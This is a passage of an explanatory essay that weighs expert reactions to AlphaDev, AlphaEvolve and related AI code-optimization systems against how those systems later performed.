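The experts whom journalists consulted about AlphaDev were mostly more restrained than the headlines. Peter Sanders, who co-wrote the 2021 study of sorting networks that DeepMind cites, called it "an interesting new approach" in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google DeepMind's game-playing AI just found another way to make code faster* (2023), a repost of a news story. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Nature that he saw nothing "particularly deep" in the science but found the engineering "phenomenal". Both judgments have been right so far, since a conventional search on a notebook computer later found equally short routines and DeepMind's code is still in the library after four years.

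Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT, who wrote a commentary for the journal, told Axios that AlphaDev would not bring major improvements to the best AI models without "significant additional research", but that it could make the infrastructure for training them more efficient. Two years later, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, though it is a different kind of system. His commentary praised AlphaDev most for learning without any examples, but this was a less accurate guide to later systems. AlphaEvolve, KernelEvolve and AVO all rely on language models trained on enormous amounts of human-written code.

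In the best comment on Slashdot, a reader answered the complaint that a human should already have written special code for such small sorts. He wrote that people look for an optimization only if they believe there is one to find, and that nobody wants to touch code everyone assumes is optimal. The library's history supports him, since it lacked branch-free routines for years after researchers had published them.

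Davis's review of AlphaEvolve from June 2025 is the most detailed early assessment by an outsider. Besides the savings at Google, two things impressed him:

- AlphaEvolve worked on many kinds of problem. FunSearch had succeeded on four mathematical problems and AlphaEvolve on thirteen, while AlphaTensor, in his account, had turned out to be a dead end beyond matrix multiplication.
- It needed thousands of samples from a language model where FunSearch had needed millions. Davis thought this remarkable and wanted to know how DeepMind had done it.

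The first point has held up well, as AlphaEvolve matched or improved the best known results on most of 67 problems later in 2025. Much of the saving in the second point may come from better language models rather than a better search, since in 2026 Gideoni and colleagues came close to AlphaEvolve's results on several problems with at most 2,000 independent samples and no evolution.

Davis also got some things wrong. He found no sign that AlphaEvolve had written code in any language except Python, but the announcement describes a change to a circuit in Verilog, a chip design language. He saw "zero evidence" that the system would be useful for science outside mathematics. Schrödinger's fourfold speedup is some evidence now, although the company reported it as a customer in Google's own publication, and it is a gain in software speed rather than a scientific discovery.

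Huan Sun of Ohio State University said she would stay sceptical until a broader community had tried such systems, and Frieder was waiting for an open-source version. One, OpenEvolve, appeared within three weeks. Tests of open-source systems later justified Sun's and Frieder's caution by showing that much simpler methods often do about as well on mathematical problems. But those tests don't cover the savings inside Google, and the customer results from 2026 aren't independent.

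A quick correction can reach readers together with the original claim, as it did in some coverage of the AI CUDA Engineer. In the February 2025 issue of the AI newsletter *Import AI* (issue 401), Anthropic co-founder Clark reported both the claimed 10x to 100x speedups and the flaw in Sakana's evaluation, though the heading still called the kernels "dramatically more efficient". He also predicted that at least one AI-optimized CUDA kernel would be in wide use by the end of 2025. Meta's KernelEvolve comes closest to fulfilling that prediction, but its kernels serve only Meta's models, so whether he was right depends on what counts as wide use.
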